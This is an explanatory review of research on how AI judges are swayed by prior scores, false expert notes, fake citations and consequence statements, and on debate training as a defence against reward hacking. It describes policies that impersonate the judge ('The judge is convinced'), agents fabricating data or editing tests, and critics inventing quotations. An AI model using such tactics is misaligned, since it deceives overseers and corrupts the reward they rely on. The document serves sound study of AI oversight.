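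The researchers call this anchoring, after the human tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The evidence for that reading is mixed. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the drop was nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have reacted to the mention of an earlier failure rather than to the specific score. On a summarisation task, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point of prior score, which looks like anchoring. The third condition also added the attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the prior score.

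It is also debatable how much the judges erred. They could not tell that the scores were random, and in a real pipeline a failed first attempt is some evidence about the second. That might justify a small drop, but it doesn't explain why the drop was the same size after a prior score of 1.0 as after one of 3.9.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the summarisation task: instructing GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and warning it to disregard prior scores and revision metadata. The score dropped by 0.43 without a remedy, 0.63 with the criterion-by-criterion analysis and 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped the score from following the prior score, but GPT-4.1 still marked the text down when the metadata was present. The test used one model and one text, so it is weak evidence about warnings in general.

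The same remedies worked better on a real classification task. The data were 441 human-labeled messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it saw only the message, but 11% when it also saw the classifier's wrong label.

For the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers picked a wrong label at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly on its own, 17 (10%) flipped to the planted label. With the warning, 7 of 163 flipped, and overall accuracy was 74% with or without the planted label. Step-by-step analysis showed no clear benefit, as 20 of 149 flipped.

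### Other agents' opinions

Other models' opinions can influence a judge in the same way as an earlier verdict. In a multi-agent system, several models discuss a problem before one gives the final answer, and a judge may read the whole discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on how the judge rates that answer.

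The researchers had a model answer a question, showed it the invented opinions of six named peers, and had it answer again. These opinions changed the answers considerably. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average estimated probability that an answer endorsed a chosen false claim rose from 14% without peers to 33% when all six supported the claim. Six judges then rated the same final answers from 1 to 5, once without seeing the peers' opinions and once with them.

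Guerra and colleagues summarise each judge's reaction to peers in a coefficient γ, which is positive if the judge rates an answer higher after seeing six correct peers and lower after six wrong ones. In their model, showing correct peers multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by exp(γ), and showing wrong peers divides the odds by the same factor. Mistral-7B had a γ of 0.64 on TruthfulQA, or a factor of about 1.9. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini all had negative coefficients, so they rated an answer lower after seeing correct peers. Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted.

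A negative coefficient may reflect contrast, where an answer looks worse beside correct ones and better beside wrong ones. The study can't confirm this because its statistical model doesn't include whether the answer agreed with the peers. The two reactions distort comparisons in opposite directions. If a developer wants to measure how much damage misleading peers do, a judge like Mistral will exaggerate it and a judge like GPT-4o will understate it. Averaging their estimates gives a reasonable figure only if the errors happen to cancel.

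### What a low score will lead to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges grade differently when told what their grades will lead to. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The neutral prompt did not mention consequences. Three other prompts each added a short statement saying that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

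The pool contained safe answers, refusals, plainly harmful answers and borderline answers, which the researchers had a model write to be subtly harmful. Verdicts on the borderline answers changed most. On prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of the borderline answers unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide deployment, a relative reduction of 29.6%. Across the three judges and three statements, the reductions for this group ranged from 6.9% to 29.6%, with a mean of about 16%. Gupta and colleagues give the mean as roughly 17% and describe the range as if it covered all kinds of response, but the range applies only to the borderline answers on HarmBench.

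The effect is much weaker on a second collection of prompts, WildGuard. In its nine comparisons for borderline answers, judges became more lenient in five, stricter in three and did not change in one, with an average change of about one percentage point. Across all kinds of response in both collections, the rate of "unsafe" labels fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. This is a clear lean towards leniency, but the comparisons are not independent, because the three statements share one neutral baseline for each judge and kind of response.

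A more lenient verdict is sometimes correct. Under all three statements, Qwen wrongly labelled 7.3% of the safe HarmBench answers unsafe, down from 10%. The right verdict on borderline answers is also debatable. For example, some careful human graders would pass a response that accurately explains which household chemicals give off toxic vapour when mixed but leaves out any safety advice.

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment statement to make judges stricter, since passing a harmful model would then expose millions of people to it. The judges became more lenient too. The researchers suggest that training has made the models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But the judges may instead have reacted to the extra text, since all three statements began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and the neutral prompt had no filler of similar length. Testing a prompt with an equally serious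 but irrelevant statement would help decide between these explanations.

The paper's most quoted claim is probably that this influence doesn't show up in the judge's chain of thought. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought in 4,560 judgments for signs that the stated consequences had figured in its reasoning, and found none. But they searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence". At least a few of these would probably occur in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, whether or not the prospect of retraining affected the judgment, so a count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked as intended. The studies of author labels support unacknowledged influence well, but this result adds less to that evidence than it seems to.

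### Judges that can check the work

All the judges so far could only read. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that can also run code or query a database trust what they find over what somebody else concluded. It used four judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. (The results tables list Opus 4.7, but a few passages call it Opus 4.6.) Each judge received the full record of an agent's work, along with tools to inspect the result, and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task.

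The roughly 980 tasks came from five datasets. SWE-Bench-Verified contains 500 repairs to real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains command-line tasks. The other three, all from AJ-Bench, cover databases, file systems and web research. Automatic checks supplied the ground truth, so the researchers could count harmful flips.

Each judge graded every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then graded each task three more times with a note in its instructions that contradicted this verdict without giving reasons. If the judge had passed the work, the note said that a domain expert had already reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that it left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the work, the note said that the expert had found all requirements met.

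The table shows the results over all five datasets. In the false-notes column, a note appears only where the judge was right. In the last column, a note contradicts every verdict, so the judge also gets credit for errors that the note corrects.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy, no note | Accuracy, false notes only | Accuracy, note against every verdict |
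|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues summarise this as up to 40% of correct verdicts overturned, roughly Opus's overall rate. On single datasets, the rate ranged from 3% (Sonnet on software repairs) to 77% (Qwen on databases, though that is 36 of only 47 verdicts). Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with false ones, so a developer choosing among the four by accuracy on clean prompts would have picked the judge that false notes swayed most.

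Sonnet may have seemed resilient partly because it had produced the work it was judging in the software and command-line datasets, and a judge may be less likely to condemn its own output. On the three AJ-Bench datasets, where the work came from a variety of agents, the note overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 22% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

Some of these flips are probably ordinary inconsistency. A judge that was split two to one the first time may well reverse itself the next, and the experiment had no second round without the note to show how often that happens. This matters more for a weaker note that the researchers also tried, in which somebody admitted to having only skimmed the work but thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note in the same setup, and it is hard to say how much of the 8% the note caused.

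The notes in this experiment were also unusually inaccurate. They contradicted every verdict of a judge who was right three times in four, so they were wrong three times in four. A real reviewer should do better. The flip counts give a rough estimate of how accurate notes must be to help. Opus made 287 harmful flips and 150 helpful ones. If a reviewer's errors were unrelated to Opus's, and notes that agreed with Opus changed nothing, showing the notes would raise Opus's accuracy if they were right more than 287/(287 + 150), or 66%, of the time. For Sonnet the threshold is 49%.

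Both figures are below the judges' own accuracy, which was the break-even point in the earlier model of deference. They are lower because these judges gave way more readily when they were wrong. This suggests some good sense, but a note that was usually false still made the judges less accurate.

### Wording, source and placement

Brown and colleagues tested what makes a note persuasive by giving Sonnet 4.6 failed pieces of work and asking it to mark each of seven or nine possible types of error as present or absent. They then added a note naming all the types and measured what share of those Sonnet had marked absent it now marked present. A score of 100% would mean that it accepted every suggestion. Nobody had established which errors were really there, so the score measures only how much Sonnet's answers shifted.

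A plain statement that the work contained the errors scored 65%, while a request to check for them scored 22 to 24%. More confident wording also scored higher, with "definitely" at 62%, "likely" at 41% and "possibly" at 22%. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as filler text of the same length, so merely mentioning an earlier review seems fairly harmless.

The score fell from 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert to 69% for an unnamed reviewer, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier LLM judge. A note with no stated source scored 62%, higher than one from either automated source. In the studies of author labels, however, work from an "unknown source" came last. Perhaps a judge treats a note without a source as part of its instructions, but treats the words "unknown source" as a reason for doubt.

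The results for placement support the same conclusion. The strongest wording scored 77% in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, and 66% in a message at the end of the agent's record. It scored 43% inside the record, as one of the agent's own turns, and repeating it 25 times there made no difference. This is mildly good news for developers, because they control the system prompt, while an agent can normally write only to the record of its own work.

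Notes that the work had failed usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes that it had succeeded. On the database tasks, failure notes overturned 61% of correct verdicts of success, while success notes overturned 34% of correct verdicts of failure. On the command-line tasks, the figures were 28% and 5%. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% for failure notes and 36% for success notes. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' own passing tests made it hard to convince judges that those repairs had failed. In training, a false report of failure would withhold reward from good work, while a false report of success would reward bad work.

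### How the judges went wrong

The researchers sorted the harmful flips into three kinds, using other language models to compare each judge's record with and without the note.

Over-trust, in which the judge finds the right answer and then abandons it, accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Both models could confirm this with a query, and the judge in this case did. It counted the 200 rows, checked the required fields and sampled individual records, but still marked the work as failed, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

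In other cases the judge invented a reason, which Brown and colleagues call hallucination. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the correct folders. It then decided that the folders were a backup copy and that the real check would look elsewhere, although the judge's own commands showed that it was in the right place.

The remaining kind is under-investigation. In one case, an agent was asked to analyze a company database with about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 instead. The judge discovered this by querying the real tables when it had no note about the work. When it was given a note that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30, called the made-up data a "minor concern" and gave the work 95%. The two smaller judges, Qwen and GPT-OSS, hallucinated and under-investigated more than the Claude models did.

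Three people checked the sorting on 97 flips without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73% of the flips to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination (invented evidence). The models had assigned hallucination 26 times and the people only 9, so the paper's figures for hallucination are too high. Over-trust is still the main problem.

These cases also complicate the claim that judges hide what influenced them. The judge in the database example named the expert and said it was deferring, while judges that had seen only an author label gave reasons about clarity or completeness. A judge may be more open about a cue when the prompt presents it as a legitimate reason to change the verdict. If so, reading its reasons will reveal open deference, but not whether the note made it read the same evidence more harshly. In one case of such a harsher reading,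 an agent had called a Chinese fiddle a "huqin" where the museum's title was "erhu", which is a type of huqin. The judge knew this relationship in both runs, but it passed the answer without the note and failed it with the note.

Telling the judge to investigate harder may not help. The Claude judges flipped more often on tasks where they took more steps (a correlation of about 0.2), while the smaller judges flipped less often on such tasks. Brown and colleagues conclude that more effort doesn't protect the Claude models, but the correlation alone can't establish that, because difficult cases probably lead to both more steps and more doubt.

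### Warnings and checklists

Brown and colleagues tried four protections on Sonnet 4.6. In this test, the note led the model to reverse 18% of its correct verdicts, more than in the main experiment, and to correct 30% of its wrong ones.

| Protection | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to any stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
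| Guidance distilled from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns a "fail" with no specific fault cited | 16% | 29% |

The simplest protection, a warning, worked best, but it may do worse in practice because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of cue the judge would face. Including the results from Kapetanovic and colleagues, warnings have partly worked twice and failed once.

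Brown and colleagues stress that the protections removed more helpful flips than harmful ones, and they argue for teaching judges to weigh earlier verdicts properly instead of hiding them. Their comparison is a little misleading, because one percentage is a share of correct verdicts and the other is a share of wrong ones. A judge that is right 75% of the time has three times as many correct verdicts to lose as wrong ones to fix. If 1,000 verdicts are each followed by a contradicting note, an unprotected judge loses 135 correct ones and fixes 75 wrong ones. With the warning, it loses about 38 and fixes 30, so its net loss shrinks from 60 verdicts to about 8, and removing the note would bring that loss to zero.

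Showing the note helps more when the reviewer is more accurate. On the same figures, and again assuming that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the judge's, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would raise the judge's accuracy by about 5 points without the warning and 2 points with it. Adding the warning helps only if the notes are right less than about 68% of the time. A developer therefore needs to know how reliable its earlier reviewers are before deciding whether to show their verdicts alone, show them with a warning, or remove them.

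Not all of the helpful flips reflected better judgment. The researchers classed 29% as lucky deference, 38% as a new reading of the same evidence, and 33% as cases where the note prompted a check that the judge had skipped. In one of these last cases, a website had blocked the page that the judge needed. The judge assumed that the agent's claim was true when it had no note, but when given a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page that showed the claim was false. A developer might get the same benefit by asking for a second, more thorough check without stating any verdict, though Brown and colleagues did not test this.

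### How often real prompts contain such cues

The researchers planted nearly all of these cues, so the flip rates don't measure how many verdicts go wrong in working pipelines. That also depends on how often prompts contain a cue and how often the cue is misleading. Suppose 10% of prompts contain a wrong earlier verdict, and a judge with 75% accuracy abandons a quarter of its correct verdicts when contradicted. About 2% of all its verdicts would then change from correct to wrong. If only 1% of prompts contained a wrong earlier verdict, the figure would be about 0.2%.

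Brown and colleagues write that a judge's prompt usually contains some context about the work, such as a reviewer's note or a label from a cheaper first screening, but they don't give figures for how often. Statements about consequences are probably rarer, since a developer would have little reason to put them in a grading prompt.

The marketing messages come closest to real use, because 222 of the wrong labels were a classifier's actual mistakes. GPT-4.1 made 23 fewer corrections when it saw the wrong labels. But a real pipeline would also show the classifier's 219 correct labels, which Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed GPT-4.1. If seeing them had raised its accuracy on the correctly labeled messages from 76% to 87%, the classifier's labels would have done no net harm. A gain of that size is plausible, given how strongly the wrong labels swayed it.

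Developers could search the prompts they already send to their judges to find out how common such cues are. None of these studies examined logs of those prompts.

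## How can a judge avoid taking a system's word for its own success?

A coding agent usually ends its work with a summary of what it did, and a research assistant supports its answers with references. The judge reads these along with the work unless a developer removes them. They are assertions, such as "all tests pass," that the system could have written whether or not they were true. A test log produced by the judge's own tools is evidence, because the system can't change it by choosing different words.

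### One program, two prompts

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that merges overlapping bookings in a calendar. The agent's code works except when one booking ends at the exact minute the next begins. The project has 40 tests, one of which covers this case. The agent's closing message claims that the code handles every edge case and that all 40 tests pass.

In the simplest setup, the judge receives the request, the code and the message. To find the fault, it has to work through the code itself, while the message tells it that there is nothing to find. A more careful developer would delete the message and have a script prepare different input:

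1. The script makes a clean copy of the project as it was before the agent started.
2. It adds the agent's changes but keeps the original test files.
3. It runs all 40 tests and saves the output.
4. It gives the judge the request, the code and the log, which lists 39 passes and names the test that failed.

The judge now only has to decide how much the failure matters. Keeping the original test files is important because an agent may learn to edit the tests. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives this as an example of behaviour that training could reinforce. A test log pasted into the agent's message is still an assertion, since the agent could have typed anything.

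The difference grows during training, when a policy can learn to claim success every time. To get a better test log, it has to write code that passes more tests. That code may still be wrong, for instance if it recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The judge should therefore still read the code, and some tests should stay hidden from the policy.

Adding the log but leaving the agent's message in place is riskier than deleting the message. Brown and colleagues' judges had tools of their own and still sometimes deferred to a false note, and the agent's message might sway them too, though probably less. But the message may also point to something worth checking. A developer can keep that information by turning each claim into an instruction for the script, so that "all tests pass" makes the script run the tests and the judge never sees the claim itself.

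### Invented references

Many claims can't be checked by running a test, so systems support them with references. A judge that can't open a reference has only the system's word that the reference exists and supports the claim. Such a reference is an appeal to authority, like the "expert" label in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, except that the system being graded can write the reference itself.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested whether fake citations sway AI judges as part of CALM, a framework for testing judges for twelve biases. They had GPT-4-Turbo invent book references, quotations from famous people and web addresses, and added these to one answer in each of 150 pairs. They counted how often a judge kept its original choice. As a baseline, they also had the judges compare unaltered pairs twice.

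| Judge | Same choice, nothing added | Same choice, invented reference added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |

The gap between the columns estimates how many choices the reference changed. It ranges from 24 points for ChatGPT to 1 point for GPT-4-Turbo, though a 1-point gap could easily be chance. Web addresses had less effect than books or quotations. The figures include changes in either direction, so they don't show how often the reference helped the answer that contained it. Ye and colleagues do, however, describe judges openly preferring an answer because it had citations.

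Newer judges also make mistakes when wrong answers come with references. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions about common misconceptions and had a model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71%, and Gemma 4 26B 51%, which is no better than guessing. The editing was also meant to weaken the correct answers, and the researchers report no accuracy for unedited pairs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of citations.

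A companion test suggests that the citations and jargon caused many of the errors, at least for Opus. The test used questions from the same collection, but made the wrong answers sound confident and the right ones hesitant. Opus was right 99% of the time, so it could usually tell which answer was true.

Warning the judge about false authority, the exact trick it would face, raised Opus's accuracy to 91% and Gemma's to 75%. Having the judge review its own verdict for bias worked less well. Of the 106 questions Opus had got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In a typical failure, the model recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased.

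Citations can also make a model too suspicious. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, with and without citations. The models assessed single claims and did not grade answers, so the results apply to judges only indirectly. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims for every model, by 3 to 22 points. On false claims, they made three models less accurate and three more accurate. The three that improved, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also lost the most accuracy on true claims. They seem to have become more doubtful of any claim with a citation.

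Genuine citations can influence judges that never open them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, which were compared by researchers who could open the sources and by four LLM judges that could not. An answer that scored one standard deviation higher on how widely and evenly it drew on sources was about 2 points more likely to win with the researchers and 5 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the LLM judges. The number of citations had mixed effects, and one judge, Skywork, strongly preferred answers with fewer. These are correlations. The analysis controlled for length and content, but answers that draw on a wider range of sources may also be better in ways it didn't capture. Even so, a policy trained on the LLM judges' verdicts could gain reward by spreading its citations across more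 sources, whether or not those sources supported its claims.

### Quotations checked against the source

If the evaluator has the source text, a simple program can check whether a quotation appears in it. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, built this check into an early experiment with models based on Claude 2. The results are now dated, but the method still applies.

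The questions were about long stories that the judge could not read. Each question had two possible answers, and a model with access to the story wrote an argument for each answer. These debaters had to put quotations in special tags. A program then searched the story for each quotation and relabelled it as verified or unverified. The match was strict, so even a harmless copying error made a quotation unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

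Radhakrishnan trained the debaters to win and the judge to pick the correct answer. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, even with training. So the arguments and quotations together added about 6 points at the start and 11 at the end. The experiment didn't test debates without the verified and unverified labels, so it can't show how much of this gain came from checking the quotations.

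For other kinds of claim, the evaluator can repeat the work. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the same research programme, gives the example of a debater who submits code that the judge can run to see whether it produces the promised output. The evaluator can also recheck a sum, a database query or a statistical result, as long as it has the data and enough computing power. Repeating a week-long experiment for every answer in a training run would be impractical.

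### Rewarding a critic for finding errors

When the evaluator can't check a claim itself, a developer can train another model to argue against the claim. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking here means that the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rises without its work improving.

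The task was competition mathematics, and each round of training went as follows:

1. A solver reasons in private and then writes a visible solution.
2. A critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique, and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
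4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained as both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a future in which developers use an older model to grade a more capable new one.

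The researchers compared debate with training in which the judge saw the solution without a critique. They also trained a policy directly on the known answers, as an approximate upper limit. In the other runs, they used the known answers only for measurement.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers the judge passes, and TN and FN the numbers of incorrect and correct answers it fails, the coefficient is

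(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

This measure is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If most of the answers were correct, plain accuracy would overstate how good a judge was if it passed nearly everything.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The share of correct answers peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In runs with a weaker judge, one such comment was "The judge is convinced". The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

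With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not use impersonation. At their best points, the policies solved 72.6% of new problems without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when trained on the known answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and on the known answers.

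The 45% figure refers to peak accuracy and does not mean that reward hacking fell by 45%. The evidence on hacking is that the judge stayed reliable for longer and the solver's accuracy did not decline. This probably matters more in practice than the two extra points at the peak, because the researchers needed the known answers to find each peak, and a developer without those answers could easily train past it.

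Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and they acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference in peak accuracy is. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in reward hacking may therefore come from slower learning. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would help settle this.

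### The critic's own assertions

A critique is also a claim, and the critic learned to exploit the judge too. One version of its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did this early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge ruled against the solver. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They acknowledge that a limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

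They worry less about dishonest critiques, because the developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the solver's first answer. They think the critic should attack as hard as it can, even by lying, if this makes the solver produce better answers. This is reasonable as long as the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. If it can't, training will reward solutions for resisting spurious attacks.

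The researchers tested this by preventing the judge from reasoning privately and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Allowing the solver a rebuttal kept the judge reliable for longer and brought the solver's accuracy almost up to the level of debate with the normal judge. A program that matched quotations, like the one in the 2023 experiment, could easily have caught the invented ones, since the solution was in the prompt.

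A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may still struggle to persuade a judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

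Other results on debate are mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps when the critic can classify answers more accurately than the judge can alone, and their data are consistent with this. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar training experiment by Wells and colleagues made the solver more accurate, but that its critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. They note that the starting model had already largely mastered the easier problems used there, and suspect this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting how long it could reason.

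### Tasks without known answers

The DeepMind study doesn't show that debate works where nobody knows the right answer. The judge and policy never used the known answers in the debate runs, so the training method could be used for essays or open-ended research, but it's unclear whether the results would carry over. A critic can often point to a mathematical error, and a judge can confirm it. If the dispute is over whether an essay is insightful, the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound critique from a merely persuasive one.

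Even in mathematics, the study checked only final answers, so a solver that reached the right number by bad reasoning would count as correct. The judge and the policy were also closely related models, and a human judging a far more capable system might fail in different ways. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on less clear-cut tasks by using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That would show whether debate brings the policy closer to the stronger judge's preferences, but that judge may have its own biases.

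Debate also assumes that both sides want to win. If a model preferred to deceive the judge, two copies of it could cooperate, for instance by having the critic raise only weak objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this limitation and intend debate for models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

### True quotations, chosen to mislead

Checking that a quotation is real does not show that it is representative. Suppose a report reads "On the two easiest of nine tasks, the system matched the human experts." A debater can quote only "the system matched the human experts", and a program that checks quotations against the report's text will verify it.

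One way to counter a selective quotation is to let an opponent with access to the same source quote the rest of the sentence. The debaters in the 2023 experiment could not do this, because neither saw the other's argument. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* reports another 2023 experiment, with human debaters and judges, in which the judge read only the excerpts that debaters selected. Judges reached about 84% accuracy, around 10 points higher than when a single adviser argued unopposed for an assigned answer, which gives a rough measure of what an opponent adds. Judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of questions.

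An opponent who replies with one equally selective fact may not help the judge much. In the earlier example, correct programs pass any given check 90% of the time and faulty ones 30%. If a program passes eight of ten independent checks, the full record favours "correct" by about 134 to 1. But if one side quotes a pass and the other a failure, the judge learns only that the program had at least one of each. This happens with 65% of correct programs and 97% of faulty ones, so the two true quotations slightly favour "faulty". The judge needs the totals, which either side could supply if the rules allowed it and the judge could verify the count.

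Another approach is to let the judge remain undecided. In the human experiment, a judge could answer "50-50" if neither side had made a complete case, even if one had argued better. This avoids some mistakes but leaves questions unanswered, and it may not suit training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with draws did no better than training without a critic.

The most reliable remedy is for the evaluator to decide what to look at. In the calendar example, an agent that truthfully quotes 39 passing tests gains nothing if the script runs all 40. With documents, the matching program could show each quotation with its surrounding paragraph, which would reveal the missing half of the sentence about the nine tasks. Showing the paragraph would not help if the contrary evidence were a hundred pages away. Neither the judge nor an opponent can recover results that the system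 never recorded.

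## How do trained judges differ from juries?

Courts dealt with truthful but selective advocates long before AI developers did. In an American jury trial, two sides choose what to present and jurors with no legal training decide what happened, so the law has detailed rules about what jurors may hear. A model that grades outputs is in much the same position as a juror, but it differs in ways that make some of these rules unnecessary and others harder to apply.

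### What juries may not hear

The Federal Rules of Evidence admit relevant evidence unless a specific rule keeps it out. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In terms of probability, evidence E is relevant to guilt G whenever P(E | G) differs at all from P(E | not G). Rule 403 then lets the trial judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its probative value. Because of the word "substantially", judges should admit the evidence in close cases.

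The label in the earlier model of deference, which pointed to the right verdict 55% of the time, would count as relevant under Rule 401 because it is about 1.2 times as likely to favour "pass" when the output is correct as when it is not. But showing the label lowered the judge's accuracy by ten points, so a court following the reasoning of Rule 403 would probably exclude it.

Other rules cover whole categories of evidence, so that nobody has to weigh each item separately. Rule 404 bars using evidence of a person's character to show that the person acted in keeping with it. For example, a prosecutor can't argue that a defendant probably started a fight because he is violent. His temper is some evidence, but jurors may give it too much weight or want to punish him for his past. The rules also restrict hearsay, a statement made outside court that one side offers to prove that what was stated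 is true. If a witness testifies that a neighbour said she saw the defendant's car, the jury can't watch anyone cross-examine the neighbour, so it has little basis for deciding how much to believe her. Both rules have many exceptions.

For graders of AI outputs, a provenance label such as "written by an expert" works like character evidence, since it invites them to infer the answer's quality from its author's reputation. An agent's claim that all tests passed works like hearsay, and so does an earlier reviewer's score.

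### Borrowing the rules for AI debate

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has proposed using evidence law as a model for AI debate. He points out that trials are among the few debates that have high stakes, aim at the truth and end with a human verdict. Many rules of evidence exclude material because the people who decide facts make predictable mistakes, so the rules amount to a list, built up over long experience, of arguments that tend to mislead. Researchers could watch for these arguments or train debaters not to make them. Alternatively, a mediator could remove arguments that break the rules before the judge sees them.

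One commenter asked why we should assume that the rules of evidence had evolved towards finding the truth. The rules might instead serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad verdicts. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated aim, that the low bar for relevance fits Bayesian reasoning, and that most exclusions make sense as corrections for imperfect reasoners. The legal system pursues its other aims mostly by other means, such as time limits on lawsuits. He conceded a few exceptions, such as attorney–client privilege, which hides relevant facts to protect a relationship, though courts interpret it narrowly for that reason.

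This reply explains the rules' aims better than it addresses the possibility that the rules are mistaken. Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so they have had little chance to learn which exclusions help. Even correction on appeal is rare. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), cite a count for 1990, when federal district courts held about 20,000 trials a year and appeals courts reversed only thirty verdicts for errors about evidence. A developer with labelled examples, by contrast, can test each rule before adopting it.

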